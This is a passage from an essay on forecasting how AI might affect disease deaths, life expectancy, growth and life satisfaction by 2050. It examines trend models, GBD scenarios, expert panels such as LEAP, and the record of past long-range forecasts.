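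Experts can still help forecast costs for technologies too new to have a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which they rate how complex a design is and how much customisation each unit needs. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for past technologies of that type. In tests on solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. For a new medicine, experts could judge whether it is more like a pill, which factories can mass-produce cheaply, or a cell therapy made separately for each patient.

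For health goals, the biggest risk is extending the wrong trend. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of reading DNA fell by more than half each year. Yet Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. New drugs became more expensive to develop even as tools for biology became thousands of times cheaper. Cheap AI might break this pattern, but its falling price is no better evidence that cures will become cheap than the falling price of DNA sequencing was.

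### Scenario models of disease

Deaths depend on many trends, such as income, smoking and vaccination. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* (GBD 2021 Forecasting Collaborators, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to combine them. It forecasts 359 causes of death and illness using more than 80 drivers of health. These include 68 risk factors, the coverage of common vaccines, temperature, and an index of income, schooling and birth rates.

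For most causes of death, the core of the model is an equation:

log death rate = starting level + effect of development + time trend + effect of risk factors + remainder

The researchers forecast the drivers, put them into the equation for each age group and country, and adjust the results so that deaths from separate causes add up to a plausible total. The time trend is a proxy for all improvement from unmeasured causes, including most medical progress.

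In the reference scenario, which is meant to be the most likely future, world life expectancy rises by 4.6 years between 2022 and 2050, with an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 6.4 years. Nearly a quarter of that gain comes from fewer deaths from respiratory infections and tuberculosis, mostly because the researchers assume that Covid-19 deaths will fall to zero by 2030. So about one of the 4.6 years is recovery from the pandemic. The age-standardised death rate falls by 26%, but the number of deaths per year rises by 51% because the population grows and ages.

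The alternative scenarios gradually remove risks until none are left in 2050. One covers unsafe water, dirty air and a warming climate, another covers child nutrition and vaccination, and a third covers smoking, poor diet, obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high blood sugar. Together they add 5.3 years to the reference forecast. The third scenario accounts for most of the reduction in illness and early death. The scenarios don't account for cost or whether people would cooperate, so they are upper limits on what removing the risks could do, not forecasts.

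To check the model, the researchers gave it data up to 2009 and compared its forecasts for 2010 to 2019 with what happened. For deaths from all causes, its typical error was 44% smaller for men, and 49% smaller for women, than if they had assumed that death rates would stay at their 2009 level. That assumption is easy to improve on, because death rates had been falling for decades, and extending the trend in a straight line would also have been more accurate. For 5 of 22 groups of causes, including mental disorders, the model was less accurate than assuming no change. The test also covered only 10 years, which is short for a forecast that runs for 28.

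The model does not account for AI breaking the trend. The researchers say they left out malicious AI, AI advances that could improve health, and mass use of the new obesity drugs because there was too little evidence to estimate their effects. The reference scenario is therefore a useful baseline in which medicine keeps improving at its usual pace, and a forecaster can add explicit assumptions about AI to it.

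For example, a 26% fall over 28 years is about 1.1% a year. If AI tripled this pace from 2035, the age-standardised death rate would fall by about 46% by 2050. If the faster pace began only in 2045, the fall would be 33%. The start date matters so much because 2050 is close, and each year spent on trials or building clinics leaves one year less for AI to reduce deaths.

### Placing a goal among past cases

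A base rate treats all the cases in a class alike, and a scenario may assume things that no country has ever done. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) defines feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions" and proposes a tool for dealing with both problems, called a feasibility space. A researcher plots past cases on a chart by what each achieved and the conditions it faced, then adds the proposed change. The change is probably feasible if it lies among past successes, but if it lies far outside them, somebody needs to explain what will be different.

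The conditions can be costs and capacities. An earlier paper, *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, argues that the usual focus on benefits and motivation "mistakes desirability for feasibility". Countries that pledged early to give up coal power, for example, tended to be rich and to have few, ageing coal plants. Their success is weak evidence that a poorer country with hundreds of new plants could do the same.

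Jewell and other researchers have used countries' past experience to project the growth of wind and solar power. One of them told North American Clean Energy that the model correctly predicted what followed when they gave it only data from 2015 (*Computational "Time Machine" Shows Solar and Wind On Track for 2°C Target*). This is encouraging, though they already knew what had happened when they designed the model.

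The same approach works for health. WHO wants tuberculosis deaths to fall by 95% between 2015 and 2035. The world was far behind schedule in 2025, so this table compares the pace now needed with the pace in some past cases. It also includes an easier goal, a 95% fall between 2025 and 2050.

| Case | Average yearly fall in tuberculosis deaths |
|---|---|
| World, 2015–2024 | 4% |
| WHO's African Region, 2015–2024 | 7% |
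| WHO's European Region, 2015–2024 | 7% |
| United States, 1945–1955 (deaths per person) | 14% |
| Needed to meet the 2035 target | 23% |
| Needed for a 95% fall from 2025 to 2050 | 11% |

The 2035 target requires a much faster pace than any of these cases achieved. Even the United States, with the first effective drugs and the world's largest economy, managed little more than half of it. The 2050 goal requires a slower yearly pace than America's in the 1950s, but the world would have to keep it up for 25 years instead of ten, and most of the deaths are in countries with much less to spend on health.

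The chart also suggests that if AI led to a cheap vaccine that protected adults for decades, the task would become more like fighting smallpox, and vaccination campaigns would then be the relevant cases. A better drug given through the same clinics would leave the goal about as hard to reach as it is now. Four cases are too few for a serious study, which would plot many countries and also measure health spending, drug resistance and HIV.

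Jewell and Cherp add that a researcher has to ask who a goal is feasible for. A health minister can spend more on tuberculosis, so an assessment written for her should treat the budget as a choice and patients' behaviour as a constraint. For an AI company, the minister's budget is a constraint too. Many optimistic claims about AI assume the company can decide for governments, donors and patients.

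### If powerful AI has no precedent

The strongest reason to distrust all these methods is that nothing like powerful AI has existed before. If AI is about to do the work of millions of tireless researchers, the record of human cancer research may be no guide to what it can do.

A similar case in mathematics is the four-colour conjecture, posed in 1852, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. By the end of 1975 it had gone 123 full calendar years without a proof. By Laplace's rule, it had a 1 in 125 chance of being proved in 1976, and that year Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with the help of computers. A forecaster who looked only at the years of failure would have missed this powerful new tool.

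Forecasters can build a reference class even for the arrival of powerful AI, but the forecast then depends almost entirely on which class they choose. Holden Karnofsky, at the time co-head of Open Philanthropy, compared several in *Forecasting transformative AI*. If every century is equally likely to be the most important in history, the chance that it is this one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A report he describes used only how long and how hard people had tried to build human-level AI without success. As of 2021, that gave an 8% chance of success by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Another extrapolated from the whole history of economic growth, which has mostly accelerated, and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky concluded that none of these starting points is strong enough to dismiss detailed arguments about AI. That seems right, but their results also differ too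 much to replace such arguments. Fisher and Severini likewise argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society come largely from different views of history, including how far back people look for the trend.

The later steps towards a social goal, by contrast, have plenty of precedents. Drugs have gone through trials, parliaments have voted on health budgets, and parents have decided whether to vaccinate their children. Even if an AI designs a perfect drug in an afternoon, the drug still has to go through steps like these.

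Greater wealth doesn't guarantee that governments will fund social goals, which matters because optimists can reply that AI will change the later steps too, for instance by making the world so rich that money stops being a problem. In 1970 the UN asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid by the middle of the decade. Their income per person has more than doubled since then, yet as a group they have never given even 0.4%. People may also refuse a good product. For example, the share of American children who had both doses of measles vaccine when they started school fell from 95% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25.

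The reply is more convincing about trials. AI may well shorten the paperwork and recruitment, so the average length of past trials probably overestimates how long future ones will take. A forecaster who expects rapid AI progress could instead use the fastest past cases, which for vaccines means Covid-19. But even in that case, most countries missed the target of vaccinating 70% of their people by mid-2022, despite effective vaccines, unusual amounts of money and the attention of every government.

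## Forecasting by asking experts

Many forecasters who expect AI to depart from past trends use expert judgement to estimate how large the departure will be. Company leaders and their critics often give their opinions, but seldom in a form that anyone can score. In a modern panel, the organisers ask a fixed group of people for numerical forecasts, specify in advance how each question will be resolved, and repeat some questions later to see who has changed their mind.

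### How a panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel is called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its 339 experts include heavily cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. In the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey, and their written explanations averaged 92 words.

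On most numerical questions, each person gives a median, the number they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. They often add a low and a high figure, such as the 25th and 75th percentiles. The "median expert" is the middle of everyone's medians, so it may be a different person on each question.

A single median hides a lot of variation. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of it comes from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between people. As an example of the disagreement, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

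Published statistics settle some questions, such as those about life expectancy. Others have no official measure, so the panel has to settle them itself. One of these concerns the three AI progress scenarios for 2030, which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise as follows:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It reviews scientific literature as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
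- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can cut years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and forecasters have to judge for themselves how widely people will use it. AI may also progress faster in some areas than in others, so forecasters have to pick the scenario that fits best overall. For instance, the mathematical proofs of 2026 seem to fit the rapid scenario, but that scenario also requires very capable robots.

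Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. A critic pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario in 2030, which is different from the scenario's probability. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* explained, someone who thinks 30% of panelists will choose a scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. The researchers corrected their wording but maintained that their main findings stood. The mistake makes it unclear how likely the experts think rapid progress is, but it does not affect their forecasts of its consequences.

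### What the panel expects for health, wealth and happiness

The Wave 10 survey ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered the benefits of AI. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with faster progress, but they expected a smaller difference between the scenarios.

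In the rapid forecast, deaths fall from about 2.3 million in 2025 to 500,000 in 2050, or about 6% a year. Tuberculosis deaths in WHO's African Region fell slightly faster than that between 2015 and 2024, but the forecast would require a similar decline worldwide, for more than one disease, over 25 years. The slow forecast implies a fall of only 1.3% a year, well below the recent 4% a year for tuberculosis worldwide. Forecasters may have had the aid cuts and drug resistance in mind, as well as the weak health systems and poverty that many of them mentioned.

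American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, to 79. Over the next 77 years, the median expert expects it to rise to 85 if AI progress is slow and to 95 if it is rapid. If death rates double with every eight years of age, reaching 85 requires death rates at every age to fall by about 40%, and reaching 95 requires them to fall by 75%. Reaching 95 would be a huge medical achievement, but the gain would be about two years per decade, less than the three that Olshansky and colleagues call radical life extension, and life expectancy would still be 55 years below Amodei's figure of 150.

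Optimists on the panel thought AI would tackle the leading causes of death in ways that could benefit most Americans. Others noted that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so the United States could gain years of life expectancy just by catching up. Many expected richer Americans to gain the most.

The median expert expects rapid progress to bring annual growth in 2050 of 5% in advanced economies and close to 6% in emerging and developing ones. Developing economies now grow more than two percentage points faster than advanced ones. That lead would shrink to about one point, and because many developing economies have fast-growing populations, their income per person might hardly catch up. Some panelists shared Korinek and Stiglitz's worry that AI would close off the usual route out of poverty. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would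 be much higher, at least 10% in advanced economies and at least 11% in developing ones.

The forecasters expect average life satisfaction to change little by 2040, however fast AI progresses. Most groups' medians rise from 5.44 on the Cantril ladder in 2025 to 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, and none exceeds 6.1. Forecasters often argued that the 2008 financial crisis, Covid-19 and recent inflation had barely changed the world average. Some expected the wealth from AI to go to a few people, or feared a "crisis in human purpose".

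Yet the same panel of experts and superforecasters expects people to value AI highly. It predicted that American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users pushes up that average. People can also be unwilling to lose something that hasn't made them more satisfied with life, particularly if everyone around them has it.

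An earlier survey suggests another reason for doubt about wellbeing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 68% of experts and 67% of the public, but only 51% of superforecasters, expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Superforecasters were also the most positive about AI's overall effect on the United States, with 70% expecting it to be good, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

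### Why economists expect less growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, and the final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region.

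Participants gave a forecast for each scenario and an unconditional forecast, which takes account of everything they believe, including how likely each scenario is. The median economist's unconditional forecast is that the economy will grow 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, which is above most official projections but close to the recent average of 2.4%. If progress is rapid, the forecast for the late 2040s is 3.5%. By 2050 the economy would be about 25% larger than in the unconditional forecast, but the median household's income would be only 7% higher, at $100,000. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023, and 55% of adults would have a job or be looking for one, down from 62%.

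The economists also expected life satisfaction to fall slightly. Their median forecast for the United States in 2050 was 6.7 on the ladder if AI progress is slow and 6.5 if it is rapid. Superforecasters gave 7.0 in every scenario.

Wave 10's forecast of 5% is well above the economists' 3.5%. Who answered explains the difference better than which countries the forecasts cover. Wave 10 covers all advanced economies rather than just the United States, but the United States has recently grown faster than advanced economies as a whole, so the wider coverage shouldn't raise the forecast. In February 2026, LEAP's members took a short version of Karger and colleagues' survey, so we can compare forecasts of American growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress. The brackets show the range of the middle half of answers.

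| Group | Karger and colleagues | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% (3.0–4.5) | 4.0% (3.1–5.6) |
| AI industry and policy experts | 5.3% (3.1–10.0) | 6.0% (3.7–11.1) |
| Computer scientists | Not included | 5.5% (3.8–10.0) |
| All experts | 4.0% (3.0–7.0) | 5.0% (3.5–10.0) |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% (2.6–5.0) | 3.4% (2.5–5.1) |
| Public | 4.5% (3.1–7.0) | 5.0% (3.5–7.8) |

LEAP's experts gave 5% here too, as in Wave 10. Economists expect less growth than people who work on AI, and they made up 57% of the experts in Karger and colleagues' sample but only 23% of those in LEAP. LEAP's experts also gave slightly higher figures than their counterparts in the other survey. A headline such as "experts expect 5% growth" therefore depends partly on how many economists the organisers invited.

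### What the experts disagree about

Two economists might give different forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that the disagreement is mainly about the pace of AI. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of forecasts among its causes.

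Imagine picking a scenario at random, using the chances the economists give it, then picking an economist, and then picking a growth figure from that economist's range for that scenario. Repeating this many times would produce a wide scatter of figures. The variance is the average squared distance of those figures from their mean, and it splits exactly into four parts:

| Source of variation among economists | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
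|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. Economists are unsure what growth will be even when they are told how fast AI will progress. Their disagreements are far more about AI's effects than about its pace.

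By a rough calculation, the economists' disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress changes an overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 percentage points. A quarter of them put that chance at 6.7% or less and another quarter put it at 20% or more, but they expected growth in the late 2020s to be only about one point higher with rapid progress than without it. Within the slow scenario alone, the middle half of growth forecasts runs from 1.5% to 2.2%, a difference of 0.7 points.

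The finding therefore depends on the economists' belief that even rapid progress would add little to growth. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, two forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% with rapid progress and about 2% without it. They give rapid progress a 10% and a 40% chance. Differences between the scenarios then account for 89% of the variance. A group that shared Amodei's expectations might well disagree mainly about the pace of AI.

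The method also understates disagreement about pace because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed widely about how likely the slow scenario was, with the middle half of answers running from 17% to 60%. Using the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios, that range corresponds to a difference of about 0.26 points in expected growth. People who chose the same scenario may also have imagined different AI, which the decomposition would count as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small because the written reasons mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Cunningham's view looks wrong about these economists, though perhaps by less than the table suggests.

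If the same pattern holds for health, a new AI test result should change a forecast of malaria deaths much less than news about clinics or aid budgets would.

### How far to trust these forecasts

Experts may keep their forecasts too close to the trend they are shown. Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently beside their questions and accept that this may have made forecasts more conservative. LEAP had a related problem when it asked experts what share of American working hours AI would assist in 2030. It gave them a starting figure of 2%, and their median answer was 18%. A later version of the source revised the starting figure to about 4%. Experts who had reached their answer by assuming ninefold growth should then have doubled it, but those who had estimated the 2030 share directly had no reason to change theirs. Organisers could measure the effect of showing historical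 data by giving it to only a randomly chosen half of the panel.

Forecasters probably predicted flat life satisfaction largely because the past trend was flat. The crises they cited are useful evidence, but they were mostly temporary and bad, so they are a weaker guide to how people would respond to a large and lasting improvement.

Some conditions are also very hard to imagine. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, customer service agent and paralegal, and robots can work in any factory. Yet the median economist expects growth below the 4.1% that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973, and unemployment of only 6%. The economists have serious reasons, since electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, AI needs power stations and chips, and the population is ageing. But someone who couldn't really picture the scenario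 might also give a number close to normal and then look for reasons. A check of growth forecasts for 2050 found that 16% of the economists and 40% of the public had given ranges and probabilities that appeared to contradict each other, though some of these contradictions may come from the curves that the researchers fitted to the answers.

Panelists also answered questions outside their fields, since LEAP recruited them for their knowledge of AI, economics and policy but asked them about tuberculosis and life expectancy. Economists and AI experts gave different forecasts for growth, which shows that it matters who answers. A similar comparison for deaths and lifespans would need epidemiologists and demographers on the panel. They might be more pessimistic about delivery, or they might know of vaccines that AI experts have overlooked.

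Another weakness is that the scenarios stop in 2030. A world where AI progresses slowly until then could still catch up in the decades before questions about 2050 or 2100 resolve. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and expected this agreement by 2050 if it happens. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

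The ten-year gap in American life expectancy in 2100 is hard to interpret because AI progress that is slow at first could catch up later. Panelists may believe that a head start in the 2030s would still matter 70 years later. They may see slow progress by 2030 as a sign that AI will disappoint for much longer, or they may have read "slow" as describing the whole century. A better question would also specify what AI can do in 2040 and 2060.

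Forecasts of AI itself can't fill this gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat technical capability, deployment and social change as separate targets. They define AGI mainly by the tasks it can perform, so a forecast of its arrival covers capability but not when people's lives will change. In a 2023 survey they discuss, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous survey. Sarma and colleagues also warn that too few forecasts in this field have resolved for anyone to check their calibration, and the record of older long-range forecasts is only a partial substitute.

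They recommend making forecasts conditional on decisions, because officials can't learn from a probability alone whether their choices would change it. Wave 10's forecasts are conditional on the pace of AI, which no health minister controls. A minister would learn more from the expected number of tuberculosis deaths in each AI scenario, with and without doubling the treatment budget.

The conditional forecasts have at least been fairly stable. In February 2026, the median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in Karger and colleagues' sample, but the two groups' growth forecasts for each scenario differed much less. This stability matters because Wave 10 closed two months before AI settled the Navier–Stokes question. The events of the autumn may have made rapid progress look more likely without much changing what panelists would expect it to lead to.

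### Rewarding honesty when the answer is decades away

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but only once somebody knows the answer. An organiser could promise a $500 prize in 2050, but at 5% interest, $500 paid 24 years from now is worth only about $155 today, and the organiser may not last that long. Karger and colleagues instead paid experts $100 an hour and offered ten $500 prizes for the best written reasons for a forecast. This encourages careful thought, though it may also reward people who argue well for a bad forecast.

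Karger and three colleagues, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 as a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how closely their answer matches the median of another group. If everyone expects the others to work hard at finding the truth, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same.

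The method is weaker when somebody knows something the others don't. Suppose a tuberculosis researcher privately expects 300,000 deaths in 2050 but thinks the other group will say 600,000. She earns most by answering 600,000, so her answer doesn't reflect what she knows. Groups may also settle on an obvious number, such as an extension of the current trend, which would make anchoring worse. Organisers can reduce these problems by letting people share evidence before they forecast and by asking separately for their private views.

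LEAP's question about the scenarios uses a similar method. It asks what future panelists will say, so researchers can score the answers in 2030 even though no official statistic measures "rapid progress". But asking it this way is confusing, and many people probably misread the question.

Short-term proxy questions, like those in the conditional trees about AI and human extinction, still allow rewards to be based on real events. The Forecasting Research Institute compared those questions by their value of information, which reflects how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer.

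For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the three infectious diseases will kill fewer than 500,000 people in 2050. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a new tuberculosis vaccine will succeed in a large trial by 2032. Success would raise her forecast from 30% to 50%, and failure would lower it to 20%, so the result would move her forecast by about 13 points on average. She also gives a one-in-four chance that AI will design a promising new tuberculosis drug by then. Her forecast would rise to 33% if it does and fall to 29% if it doesn't, an average move of only 1.5 points. The vaccine trial is therefore a much better proxy, although it is less informative about AI.

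Metaculus' *Frontiers Disease Prevention Report 2026* (2026) collects professional forecasters' answers to questions of this kind. Their median forecast is 226 million vaccinations by 2040 with MTBVAC, a possible replacement for today's tuberculosis vaccine. The number could be much higher if a large trial in infants succeeds, and close to zero if the vaccine fails in both of its intended uses. For malaria, their forecasts for the first open release of gene-drive mosquitoes cluster around 2036. They consider the technology nearly ready and see politics as the main obstacle, because a regulator who approves a release risks their career and gains little if it succeeds.

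A forecaster who does well on these proxy questions has shown that they understand trials and regulators. They could still be wrong about how much a vaccine would reduce deaths by 2050, and a payment made in 2032 can't depend on whether they are right. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking new proxy questions every few years, each closer to the final outcome: first whether the vaccine works, then how many people receive it, and finally whether deaths fall faster where more people receive it.

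## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Forecasts for 2050 from trend models and expert panels deserve trust only if similar methods have worked over similar periods. Few people have tested this, because a study of 25-year forecasts that starts today won't have results until the 2050s. Most of the evidence comes from old forecasts that somebody later found and scored.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

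In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts have been and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from it, partly because the forecasts were vaguely worded.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Verbal estimates are too ambiguous to use instead. In 1961 American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

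Muehlhauser also found almost no baselines, such as a poll of educated people at the time, so he couldn't tell how hard the forecasts had been. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since as far as he could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never went back to check their forecasts. Old forecasts may not be comparable with new ones. It is probably harder to predict which party will win the election after next than whether a steady trend will continue, and forecasters today know more about base rates and calibration than most people did in the 1980s.

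Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. From the 1980s, Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts about world politics from experts. People often cite the results as proof that experts do no better than chance when forecasting more than five years ahead. When Muehlhauser checked the figures, he found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. At the time of his check, Tetlock had scored very few forecasts of ten years or more.

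### Forecasts over 25 years

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

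The researchers chose nuclear status and borders because both change slowly. Nobody could sensibly predict who would be the American president in 25 years, and anyone could see that Iceland was unlikely to build a nuclear bomb. On questions between those extremes of difficulty, an expert might be able to make the kind of forecast a structural engineer makes about houses on a steep slope. The engineer can't say when a house will slide, but can say which houses are most at risk and how fast the risk builds up.

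The table shows how well forecasters distinguished cases that changed from cases that didn't. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that changed than to a randomly chosen case that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and always giving the changed case the higher probability scores 1. The figures come from the researchers' reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

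| Topic | Forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | Both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than well-educated generalists, and their lead grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. On average, specialists gave Pakistan a 71% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, while generalists gave it 51%. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes.

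Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, attributed the difference to how regular the causes are. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for each. Borders change for many reasons specific to each place. If he is right, specialists should be useful on questions such as which countries will eliminate malaria, where the requirements are well known. They should be less useful on whether people will become more satisfied with their lives.

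This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, but there isn't much of it. Only four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 ones counted as proliferation specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Every correct warning about a new nuclear power concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also accept that they chose fairly easy questions and that the period was calm.

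The results also depended on luck. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no such war happened, but the same reasoning would have scored worse if one had. Similarly, people who expect AI to leave health and income trends unchanged will look accurate every year until those trends change, if they ever do.

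### Scoring old technology forecasts

Researchers have scored hundreds of old technology forecasts. The share judged correct varies so widely between studies that much of the difference must come from which forecasts were chosen and how they were scored.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reported that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. Those about computing and communications were more accurate, with about 80% correct. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) took "very likely" to mean a probability of 90% or more and concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been badly overconfident.

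Forecasts of military technology seem to have done better. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts for 2020 that writers had made in the 1990s and rated their overall accuracy at about 76%. Such forecasts may be easier because armies plan their weapons decades ahead.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Forecasts based on quantitative methods, such as trends, were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when something would happen. Experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. When the timing was wrong, events happened early as often as late, contrary to the common belief that new technology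 usually arrives late.

Muehlhauser commissioned a larger study from one of the same researchers, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which was meant to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and counted it as a hit if the timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon. Muehlhauser listed some odd results of this method in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy review. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2% in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the forecast counted as a miss because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Forecasts that nothing would change often received a timing error of zero. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

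### Did futurists do well or badly?

Holden Karnofsky and the software engineer Dan Luu looked at similar evidence in 2022 and reached opposite conclusions. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky had the research firm Arb score the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these science fiction writers because they had not become famous for being right. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky thought this respectable for casual guesses, especially since many of Asimov's were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars.

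Luu assessed futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Patrick Dixon was the most accurate of the rest, and he was right 10% of the time. Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, though his admirers had claimed 86%.

Part of the gap comes from scoring. Karnofsky left out predictions that Arb had marked as ambiguous or near misses, and Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. If all of those count as wrong, Asimov's rate falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Luu also found that Arb had marked some statements as right although they said only that something "may well" happen. But even with harsh scoring, the novelists did much better than Luu's futurists. They may have been better forecasters or made easier predictions, and neither Karnofsky nor Luu had a baseline that could show which.

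Luu's explanation of why the forecasts failed is more useful than the percentages. The worst forecasters applied one big idea to everything, while the better ones knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within ten years. According to Luu, the true rate at the time was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil had started from an inflated figure and assumed that growth would speed up, though a simple plot of the data showed no acceleration.

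### Forecasting social change

Few studies have tested forecasts of wellbeing. The main one is *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, which the Forecasting Collaborative published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. In 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received past data on American life satisfaction, political polarisation, prejudice and similar topics, and predicted monthly figures for the following year. In a second round, 120 teams made forecasts with six more months of data.

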